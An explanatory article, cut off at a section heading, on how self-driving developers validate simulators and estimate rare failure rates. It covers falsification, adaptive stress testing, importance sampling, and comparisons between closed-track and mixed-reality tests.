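Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of AI in physical systems. Koopman warned that designing such systems with synthetic data creates risks that nobody fully understands. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asked. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, criticised the use of simulated data both to build and to validate world models, and said developers are not testing enough.

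Waymo replied by pointing to its safety record, which then covered 127 million miles without a human driver. This is strong evidence about the cars but only indirect evidence about the simulator, because the cars might drive well as a result of their road experience even if the World Model predicts their behaviour incorrectly. Waymo also told Axios that internal benchmarks showed its model to be the most realistic yet, but its announcement of the model includes no measured comparison with real drives.

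Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, had a more direct answer. It cited a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, which it had published a year earlier. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains the method. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface. It then lets the same version of the driving software drive through the simulated scene, usually for tens of seconds, and compares the truck's path with the real one:

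realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder and chief executive, makes a good case for comparing individual drives instead of overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality, but for different reasons. In simulation, it might detect pedestrians who aren't there in crowded scenes, while in reality it mistakes pieces of tyre on the motorway for something dangerous. The statistics would match even though the simulator reproduced none of the real mistakes. Comparing paths is also better than comparing images, because it measures what the truck does.

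The score is hard to interpret because Urtasun does not state what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a difference of 0.3% would be about 2.5 metres for a truck that drives for 30 seconds at 100 km/h. This would matter little if the simulated truck was further along its lane than the real one, but a sideways difference of 2.5 metres would put much of the truck in the next lane.

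An average can also hide large errors. Suppose Waabi compared 1,000 pairs of drives, and the relative distance was 0.1% in 990 of them and 20% in the other ten. The score would be 99.7%, even though the simulated truck behaved very differently in ten cases, which could be the emergencies. Urtasun's article does not give the number of comparisons, the spread of the results or the worst one. Its five examples, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%, all involve routine motorway driving, such as changing lanes, taking an exit or making room for merging traffic.

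Similar paths don't guarantee the same verdict either. If two paths differ by 30 centimetres, one could result in a near miss and the other in a collision. The simulated and real trucks can also follow the same path despite perceiving different things, for example if the simulated truck fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. The error would show up in the path only if the pedestrian stepped into the road.

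These details matter because Waabi wants to use simulation as a large part of its evidence on whether its trucks are safer than human drivers and can operate without a safety driver, as Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025). She argued that if the truck drives the same way in both settings across very many realistic situations, this shows that simulation and reality are equivalent.

Waabi's reply answers Koopman's question only for situations the company has recreated from real drives, which provide the ground truth. When a model invents a scene, there is no real drive to compare it with. Even recreating a drive is easier than predicting an unfamiliar situation, because the simulator starts from a detailed copy of what happened. Developers can extend the comparison to some dangerous situations by staging them on a track with dummies, but not to events such as tornadoes.

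## Searching the simulator for rare failures

Developers search a simulator for rare failures so that they can fix them and estimate how often they would happen in actual use. They need the estimate to judge whether the car is safe enough. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding failures and estimating their frequency as separate tasks. If a search produces 500 collisions in 1,000 runs, the collision rate in traffic is not 50%, because the search was designed to pick scenarios likely to end in a collision.

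### Lowering a safety score until it turns negative

Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated right turn past a hesitating pedestrian. The car ran Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Their set-up illustrates the usual steps:

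1. Choose the parameters and their ranges. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres, then paused for 1 to 3 seconds.
2. Write down the requirement. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian.
3. Turn the requirement into a score that becomes negative when the car violates it. Here, the score was the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5 metres.
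4. Run a scenario, use its score to choose the next one, and continue until the score is negative.

The score, which engineers call robustness, shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure. If longer pauses lower the score from 3.4 metres to 1.6 and then to 0.3, the search should try an even longer pause. Pass/fail results would not have shown this trend, because all three tests would have passed.

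Fremont and colleagues skipped the optimisation in step 4 and drew parameter values at random. About 2% of their 1,294 simulated cases violated the requirement, and they used the results to choose track tests. Most of the violations lay close together, but others occurred when the pedestrian set off late. The researchers saw no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. Random sampling was good enough at a failure rate of 2%, but if failures were one in a million, finding one would take a million runs on average.

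Engineers often write more complicated requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The score then follows fixed rules: "always" takes the lowest value over time, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. For example, two aircraft should always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. If they are 700 feet apart horizontally and 40 vertically, the two margins are 200 and −60 feet, so the score at that moment is 200. That score makes the situation look comfortable, although aircraft flying towards each other can close 200 feet in under a second. Engineers can rescale the margins, but Corso and colleagues note that they may not know the right ranges in advance.

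An optimiser that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a scenario that is more dangerous than similar ones but still safe. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a change that makes the scenario less dangerous. At one setting, it has a 37% chance of accepting a change that raises the score by half a metre, but only a 2% chance of accepting one that raises it by 2 metres. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used a version of this method to test Apollo in scenarios from a Chinese crash database. The method covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing or a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best scenarios found so far.

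If falsification finds no failures, the car may be safe or the search may have missed one. *Part-X* describes this lack of a guarantee as a major obstacle to using falsification in certification. Its algorithm also estimates the probability that failures exist and identifies the regions where they may occur.

### Finding the most likely path to failure

The pedestrian in this example follows a fixed script with three parameters, but a real pedestrian can change speed at any moment. If a simulated pedestrian can make any of ten movements at each of 50 moments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible paths.

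Adaptive stress testing builds the path one moment at a time, searching for the most likely way to reach a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated it on a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, a program called the solver chooses what the environment does next, such as how the pedestrian accelerates or how large a sensor error is. The simulator applies this choice, lets the car react, and reports how likely the choice was and whether a failure occurred. The solver learns over many runs by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

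The reward at each moment is the logarithm of the probability of the solver's choice. A run that ends without a failure also gets a large penalty. Probabilities multiply along a path, so their logarithms add up, and the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. Suppose the car fails if the pedestrian makes three movements that each have a 10% chance, or a single movement with a one-in-a-million chance. The total rewards are 3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −6.9 and ln 0.000001 ≈ −13.8. The higher reward steers the solver toward the three movements, which together have a probability of one in 1,000.

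Because the solver is rewarded for likely movements, it may learn to make only ordinary ones and never cause a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. A common remedy is to make the final penalty larger the further the pedestrian is from the car. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used an algorithm that saves situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. It found failures at a pedestrian crossing without the distance-based penalty, in cases that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

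Lee also describes a version that compares two systems and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. Developers could use it after an update to look for situations that the old software handled safely and the new software does not.

### Repeated and absurd failures

A search can return the same failure many times, because once it has found a good solution, it tends to keep searching nearby. It can also return collisions that no car could have prevented.

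Both problems appeared when Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. They asked for 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. They repeated the search with an extra reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found:

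| Type of failure | Original reward | Extra reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Following car comes too close to the leading car | 0 | 6 |

With the extra reward, the search found two new problems, but the pedestrian still caused most of the failures. In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, the researchers therefore counted a collision only if the car had behaved improperly. They judged this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for calculating safe distances and for how a car must respond when a gap becomes too small. In most of the collisions they then found, the car had broken the rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused the car to drive into the pedestrian without stopping.

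Fault rules can also remove useful failures. A car might obey every rule and still hit a hesitating pedestrian whom a cautious driver would have avoided by slowing earlier. Some researchers penalise simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws, which makes the scenarios more reasonable but can exclude dangers that real drivers cause. It makes sense for developers to set aside the collisions these rules would exclude and review them instead of deleting them.

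### Estimating a failure rate of one in a million

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability θ is to draw scenarios from the operational profile and count the failures. In n runs, the count averages nθ and typically varies by about √(nθ), so the relative error is about 1/√(nθ). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if θ is one in a million. The rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same number of runs. At one minute per run, a thousand simulators would need 69 days.

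Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing scenarios from another distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. It then corrects for the change:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × Op(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here θ̂ is the estimate and xᵢ is the scenario in run i. As in the formula for θ, I(xᵢ) marks failures and Op(xᵢ) is the scenario's probability in actual use, while q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal. The scenario's weight is Op(xᵢ) divided by q(xᵢ), so if the proposal makes a scenario 100,000 times as common as in actual use, a failure in it counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

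Suppose the proposal raises the failure rate from one in a million to 10%, and every failure has the same weight, 0.00001. In 900 runs, the car fails about 90 times:

θ̂ = 90 × 0.00001 / 900 = 0.000001

The expected number of failures in the 900 runs is 90, with a standard deviation of √(900 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9, so the relative error is 10%. Importance sampling gives the same precision as 100 million ordinary runs, and one simulator could finish the 900 runs in 15 hours.

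Unequal weights can make the estimate unreliable. If 89 of the failures have a weight of 0.00001 and one has a weight of 0.01, the estimate rises to about 12 in a million, and that single failure accounts for over 90% of it. These 90 failures provide about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted failures, according to a standard measure of effective sample size. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies: limiting the largest weights by adjusting the proposal, and combining the estimate with one from ordinary sampling.

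The best proposal distribution would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they occur in use. To construct it, developers would need to know all the failures, so algorithms approximate it in stages. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of scenarios, selects those with the lowest safety scores, shifts the proposal towards them and repeats. This is efficient, but it can concentrate the proposal on the first kind of failure it finds.

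### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose that, per million encounters, a car fails an average of 0.6 times with hesitating pedestrians and 0.4 times with children who run out from behind vans. If the proposal never produces the children, the estimate settles at 0.6 failures per million instead of 1. More runs make the estimate look more precise but don't correct it.

The formula is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, only if the proposal can produce every scenario in which the car would fail. Even then, the estimate can be misleading. Suppose the proposal produces a failure involving a child once in 100,000 runs. A set of 900 runs has a 99.1% chance of including no such failure, and the estimate is then again about 0.6 per million. In the other 0.9% of cases, the failure's large weight raises the estimate to about 45 per million. The average over all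 possible sets is correct, but developers who perform just one set will almost certainly get a result that is too low.

Researchers have shown this with mathematical test problems that have several separate failure regions. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), an existing method missed the third of three regions and gave a biased estimate. A proposal that spread its samples more widely did better on the same problem. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) found that the bias of two existing methods tended to increase as failures became rarer, which is when developers most need importance sampling.

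A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the operational profile. If 10% of runs come from it, no weight can exceed 10, but 90 ordinary runs are still very unlikely to include a one-in-a-million failure. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) therefore uses several proposals and pushes them apart so that the search for failures covers different places. It gave accurate estimates on several difficult test problems, but developers testing a real driving system cannot check whether the method has found every failure region.

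### Training simulated traffic to test the car

In driving, the proposal has to control how other road users behave from moment to moment. Suppose a nearby car has a one-in-10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the test raises this to one in 10. The run's weight is then multiplied by 0.001 if the car cuts in and by about 1.11 if it doesn't. Over 100 such moments without a cut-in, the weight grows by a factor of about 37,000, so changing the traffic too often makes the weights unstable.

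*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by letting other vehicles drive normally most of the time and making them aggressive only at selected moments. Hand-written rules determined these moments. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) introduced a method for training a neural network to do this instead. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes an aggressive manoeuvre.

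Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost nothing that happens in normal driving affects whether a crash occurs. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when no crash is close from the training data and joins up the rest. On a simulated two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of the moments. On the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, the dense method learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary one made no progress.

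For the main task, the network is rewarded for the precision of the crash-rate estimate, so causing more crashes is not enough. When the researchers trained the network on data from its own increasingly aggressive traffic, the crash rate rose but the final estimate was too low. They corrected this by generating the training data the same way throughout.

The table shows how many simulated tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

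| Road and distance per test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

In mixed-reality runs on two tracks, the reduction was around 100,000-fold. On the two-lane motorway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the number of tests only 2,100-fold. If all crashes had equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, so unequal weights probably explain most of the shortfall.

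These results show that the method can reproduce the crash rate of simulated normal traffic with far fewer tests. The simulated traffic consisted of vehicles on different road layouts, and the weather did not vary. The 25-kilometre result is notable because *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that many earlier methods based on importance sampling could handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

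### Crash statistics and language models

Even normal simulated traffic may have the wrong crash rate, because recordings of everyday driving contain few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses this by giving simulated drivers a small probability of making each of several human errors. It adjusts these probabilities until the frequency of each type of crash is as close as possible to real statistics. The calculation assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This may be wrong for crashes that require two errors at once. For example, if speeding and distraction both became twice as common, crashes that require one driver to be speeding while another is distracted would become about four times as common.

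Other recent work uses crash records to find failures faster. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) raised three collision rates in simulated one-way traffic from 1.7–4.5% to 7.9–20%. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) selects real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

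Large language models can turn a written description, such as "a car cuts in and brakes", into a test scenario. Early attempts often produced code that didn't run or events that contradicted each other. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) therefore has the model write in a specialised scenario language, which software then converts into the final simulation.

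*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a scenario's requirements in temporal logic. A program checks the draft and returns errors for the model to fix. An optimiser then makes the smallest change to an existing traffic scene that meets the requirements. Each requirement states which vehicle the optimiser may move. Without this rule, the optimiser could satisfy the tested car's safety requirement by moving the attacking car out of the way, which would remove the danger the test is meant to create.

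Across six language models, 152 of 698 attempts produced a valid scenario, compared with 100 of 698 when the models wrote the optimiser's objective as code. In the comparison the researchers had chosen beforehand, the difference was only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Checking the drafts had a clearer benefit. Of the 111 drafts the checker rejected, 3 led to valid scenarios without repair and 15 after repair. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 37 pre-crash situations the US road safety agency lists. These 11 account for 47% of crashes, but one valid scenario of each type is far from a thorough test.

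Zeng and colleagues also checked that the tested car could avoid the danger. They examined 284 valid scenarios in which another car cut in or braked ahead, all generated from requirements they had written themselves. In every scenario, a car that reacted shortly after the danger became visible could avoid a collision by braking at no more than 2 m/s². This rules out absurd scenarios, but it also means that many of the 284 were easy. When the researchers required the tested car to brake harder, the share of valid scenarios in one set fell from 73% to 64%.

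These scenarios help developers find failures but not estimate a failure rate, because the language model has no information on how often each scenario occurs in actual use.

### What the estimated rate refers to

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in the simulator under the operational profile that the developers assumed. A 10% relative error on that estimate covers only random variation between runs, not errors in the profile, such as long pauses being more common than assumed.

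This kind of error is easy to correct once the developers discover it, because they can keep the runs and recalculate the weights with the new frequencies. They can also use the same runs to produce estimates for two cities with different profiles, as long as the proposal covered the failures that matter in both.

Recalculating the weights cannot correct an error in the simulator. If the simulator cannot produce a failure, no search will find it, and every weight in the formula will be multiplied by zero. The overly clean lidar data in the indoor tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues hid failures of this kind. A search is also likely to find false failures, because an optimiser exploits anything that lowers the score, including flaws in the simulator. If a programming error occasionally makes a simulated pedestrian jump a metre forward, the optimiser may find that jump long before it finds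 a real weakness in the car.

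## Repeating selected tests on a track and comparing the results

Developers check a simulator's results by repeating some of its cases on a closed track with the real car. These runs can reveal failures that occur only in simulation, as well as failures that the simulation missed. A team may manage only a couple of dozen track runs a day, so it has to choose the cases carefully.

### Choosing cases that could prove the simulator wrong

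Testers need to repeat both clear passes and clear failures on the track. If they repeat only simulated failures, they can find false alarms but not false confidence, where the system passes a test in simulation but would fail it on the track. Borderline cases are also useful because a small simulator error can change the result. However, a small error on the track, such as a dummy that sets off 0.2 seconds late, can change it too, so a changed result is weaker evidence against the simulator in a borderline case than in a clear one.

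The clear passes need the most runs because false passes among them are probably rare. Suppose the real car would fail 5% of the cases that the simulator rates as safe. If the testers choose 12 of these cases at random, they have only a 46% chance of including at least one that the real car fails. They need 59 cases for a 95% chance.

Testers can also choose cases to cover the edges of the range where they want to use the simulator. Euro NCAP requires manufacturers that submit simulated results to compare their simulator with physical tests at specified corners of a grid, such as the lowest and highest speeds. For several types of scenario, manufacturers must also compare three to five other cases, although this number is provisional.

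### Making the track safe

A soft target, such as a pedestrian dummy, lets testers continue a dangerous run to see how it ends. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) specifies a stand-in for cars, the Global Vehicle Target, which follows an international standard.

With a real person in the road, a safety driver would have to intervene too early for the test to be informative, but with a dummy the driver can let the run continue. At 30 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop. Driving software that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 7 metres with the same braking. To be sure of not hitting a real person, the driver would therefore have to brake while the software still had time to stop the car itself.

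The abort criteria can then cover everything except the dummy. For example, the team might agree to stop the test if someone enters the test area, or if the car exceeds its planned speed or leaves its planned path. A remote stop lets staff outside the car apply the brakes. It should also brake the car automatically if the radio link fails, because otherwise the team could lose this protection without noticing. A half-second delay in the link adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance at 30 km/h, so the team has to keep people further away.

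Limiting the speed of track tests reduces the possible damage, since a car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30 km/h. But if the developers want to make a claim about driving at 50 km/h, they eventually have to test at that speed or justify extrapolating from slower runs.

### The GoMentum experiment

Fremont and colleagues repeated their simulated right turn past a hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They had built a digital copy of part of the site by driving around it with lidar and cameras. Software turned the lidar data into a three-dimensional model of the road and its surroundings, and tens of thousands of photographs supplied the surface textures. The simulated and real cars used the same detailed maps.

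The pedestrian crossed in a straight line at 1 metre per second, and only the starting delay, the distance walked before the pause and the length of the pause varied. As in the search, a run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

The researchers chose seven of the 1,294 simulated cases for the track. Two were failures, three were passes close to failures, and two were passes surrounded by other passes. Both failures came from the main cluster, in which the pedestrian paused after a short walk. The researchers left out the failures with a late start because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them, so the track runs did not check that part of the simulation.

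The real car was a Lincoln MKZ with lidar and cameras, running Apollo 3.5. A motor pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start automatically when the car reached a set distance or after a set delay, so the team started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people spent half a day setting up and half a day on the runs, which came to more than two and a half person-hours per run.

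The table gives the results, with exact 95% confidence intervals:

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | 95% interval for the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision | 24% to 91% |
| Pass close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Pass far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |

Of the 15 runs that repeated a simulated pass, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The confidence interval is 68% to 99.8%, so the results are compatible with a car that is unsafe in almost a third of such runs. The intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the runs were independent. The eight runs that repeated simulated failures came from only two cases, which the researchers chose, so 5 out of 8 is a poor estimate for simulated failures in general.

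The simulator did provide information about these seven cases. Six of the 23 track runs were unsafe, and five of those six repeated a simulated failure. If the simulated and track results were unrelated, an association this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, again treating the runs as independent.

The simulator was much worse at predicting distances. In one case, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but in one of three track runs the real car came within 1.94 metres, a very near miss. In another case, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five runs.

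The near miss also shows why testers shouldn't identify borderline cases by safety margin alone. Its simulated distance of 5.85 metres was the second largest of the seven, and larger than in one of the two clear passes. The researchers had classed it as borderline because slightly different parameter values led to failures.

The distances also need care because they are measured between the centres of the car and the dummy. In the collision, the centres were 2.06 metres apart, because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre of the car. In another run, the centres came within 1.58 metres of each other without the car touching the dummy, which is possible because the side of the car is only 0.95 metres from its centre.

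To find out why the car had failed, Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings in software that shows what Apollo detected and planned. Before the collision, the car braked, then repeatedly edged forward while the dummy stood still. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, Apollo alternated between giving way and going first. In the remaining unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

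The researchers attributed the collision to perception and an unsafe run of the same test case to planning. A simulator can therefore predict a failure correctly but show the wrong cause. Developers who use it to check a repair might then fix the simulated cause and leave the real one in place.

### Virtual road users around a real car

In a mixed-reality test, a computer controls a virtual pedestrian, so the timing doesn't depend on someone pressing a button. The virtual pedestrian can also react to the car, unlike a dummy, and nobody is injured if the car drives through it.

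Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with their small indoor car. Tracking cameras measured the car's position about 100 times a second. The simulator placed a virtual camera at the same position and drew only the obstacles, which software laid over the real camera image. For lidar, the software compared the real and virtual distances at each point and kept the shorter one, so that a virtual box hid the wall behind it. The driving software reacted to the combined data, the real car moved, and the cycle repeated.

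In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved but all its sensor data came from the simulator. In the harder layout, the neural network failed all five runs, although it had passed all five in reality. The modular car failed 2 of 8, compared with 4 of 8 in reality, and hit a different obstacle. Using real wheels and motors was therefore not enough to reproduce the real pass/fail results, whereas the mixed-reality runs, which kept the real sensor data, had matched the real failure counts.

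In a mixed-reality test, the virtual obstacle may appear in slightly the wrong place, particularly when it is far away or near the edge of the image. The researchers measured how well the outlines of virtual and real obstacles overlapped, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For a single obstacle, the overlap was 0.90 at 1.2 metres and 0.68 at 1.6 metres. For two obstacles side by side, it was only 0.29 at 1.6 metres.

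Delays cause similar errors. If the measured position of a full-size car travelling at 30 km/h is 50 milliseconds out of date, a virtual pedestrian appears about 40 centimetres from where it should be. The driving software for the small car ran on a separate workstation, so the tests did not include the timing of an on-board computer.

A virtual pedestrian's appearance and behaviour also come from models. Sunlight, rain and shadows affect the real parts of the image but not the virtual person, unless engineers simulate those effects. If they send the software a list of virtual objects instead of altered sensor data, the test doesn't check detection.

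Researchers at the University of Michigan have used mixed reality with a full-size car at Mcity, the university's test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers then installed Autoware in a Lincoln MKZ, which drove on the empty track among virtual cars.

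According to the 2025 version of the study, several laps produced a variety of crashes, consistent with the simulation. In one crash, the Lincoln had the right of way but could have avoided the collision by acting earlier. These laps show that the real car also crashes in such traffic. They cannot confirm the estimated rate of one crash per 330 miles, because at that rate a few laps in normal traffic would usually include no crashes. Simulated drivers supplied the traffic both in the simulation and on the track, so the similar results don't show whether real drivers behave that way. The researchers had limited resources and aimed only to show that such track tests are feasible.

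### What other comparisons have found

Many comparisons use scaled-down cars, which are cheap and can crash harmlessly. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared virtual and physical track tests of lane-keeping software trained on recordings of a human driver. A review of 38 studies with small vehicles, cited in *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), found that researchers rarely examined differences between simulation and hardware in depth. Even the results of a careful comparison may not apply to a full-size car, which has a different weight and suspension.

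A simulator can also mislead developers who only want to know which of two systems is better. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* describes an experiment in which Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models on a small robot and in a digital copy of their laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

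Recent tests of full-size vehicles show that how closely simulation matches reality depends on what researchers compare. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to choose where to test a real car that reverses its direction in a spin. The real and simulated cars turned through the same angle, but the real car's peak rate was 40 degrees per second, compared with 208 in simulation. The simulated car did most of its turning in about 1.3 seconds, while the real one turned almost evenly throughout the manoeuvre. The simulator would be useful for predicting which way the car ends up facing, but not the forces on its tyres.

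Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about driver-assistance systems in *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*. They compared simulated tests with track data on quantities such as brake response time and the gap between vehicles, and found the two largely interchangeable in a number of scenarios. They propose using correlation thresholds to decide where simulation could replace physical tests for regulatory approval.

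Correlation alone would be a risky criterion. Suppose the simulated car stops 4, 6 and 8 metres from the target in three tests, and the real car stops 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 metres away. The correlation is perfect, but the simulator overstates the safety margin by 1.5 metres every time. A threshold for approval therefore also needs a limit on the size of the error, like the limits Euro NCAP sets.

Simulators can also disagree with one another. A 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and the results also differed from reality. Developers can use such disagreements to choose track tests. If one simulator consistently passes a case that another consistently fails, at least one must be wrong, and a few track runs may show which.

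### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When the track and the simulator disagree, developers should start by repeating both runs to see whether the disagreement is consistent. In the GoMentum case with the near miss, the other two track runs had minimum distances of 5.73 and 6.36 metres, close to the simulated 5.85. The simulator had predicted a typical run fairly well but missed an occasional failure. When Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulation five times, the car also took a slightly different path each time. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. They suggest that large variation may be a sign that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

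The next step is to replay the real inputs in simulation, because the track run may not have followed the plan. For example, a dummy triggered by hand starts slightly early or late. Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, using the actual timings. The simulated and track paths still differed by an average of 0.9 to 1.4 metres, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 metres between repeated simulations, so the timing of the dummy did not explain the whole difference.

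*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise uses data from vehicle tests to adjust the simulated scenarios before comparing the results. Engineers need to restrict these adjustments to inputs they measured, such as the dummy's starting time. If they also change unmeasured values until the results agree, they may hide the error they are looking for.

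If the mismatch remains, engineers can isolate the component responsible by keeping one part of the two runs identical:

| What engineers keep the same | What they compare | Likely source of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, throttle and brake commands | How the real and simulated cars move | The model of the car's motion |
| The car's path | What the software detects | The simulated sensors or scenery |
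| Exact obstacle positions, given directly to the planner | Whether the mismatch disappears | Perception, if it does |

Lambertenghi and colleagues used the first comparison on their small car. With the same steering commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only 14% too small on right turns. In their test with exact obstacle positions, which had traced the modular car's failures to its lidar, the difference between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

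For *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) put a full-size Toyota RAV4 on rollers and fed simulated camera images to its driving software. They then moved a virtual car along the recorded path "as if on rails" and logged what the vision system detected in different weather and light. Because the path is fixed, an early detection error cannot change the later images, so engineers can see how weather and light alone affect perception.

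Once engineers know which component's model is inaccurate, they can correct it, preferably by adding a physical effect that they can measure. At GoMentum, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope. This is plausible because small slopes can matter. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared simulated and real runs of an autonomous racing car at Monza and found that including the track's slopes and banking improved the match, even though both are small.

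Fremont and colleagues attributed the near miss to Apollo's indecision about whether to give way, which its developers would need to fix separately from correcting the simulator. It makes sense to test the corrected simulator with the old software first, to see whether it now reproduces the occasional near miss. After the software is fixed, the near miss may no longer occur on the track, so there would be no real one to compare with the simulation.

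The last step is to test the corrected simulator on cases that the engineers did not use to correct it. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the small car's simulator was probably tuned on right turns, so testing it on more right turns would have made its steering look much more accurate than it was. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a program that produces new cases by recreating a recorded drone flight in simulation, then altering the surroundings to make the flight harder. The robot maker ANYbotics adopted the method for its four-legged robot and found weaknesses that manual testing had missed. Car developers could generate variations of a recorded track run in the same way and test some of them on the track.

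The team also needs enough repetitions to tell whether a repair to the car has worked. The near miss occurred in one of three runs. If its true frequency is one in three, three safe runs after the repair would be weak evidence that it worked, because the unrepaired car would have a 30% chance of doing the same. The team would need eight safe runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

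## Combining simulated and physical results into one estimate

After the track tests, developers have many simulated results and far fewer physical ones. Combining the two can give a more precise estimate of the real car's performance than the physical results alone, without carrying over the simulator's errors. The usual methods rely on matched runs and work much better for everyday measurements, such as the distance a car keeps from a pedestrian, than for rare harm.

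### Why pooling gives a biased answer

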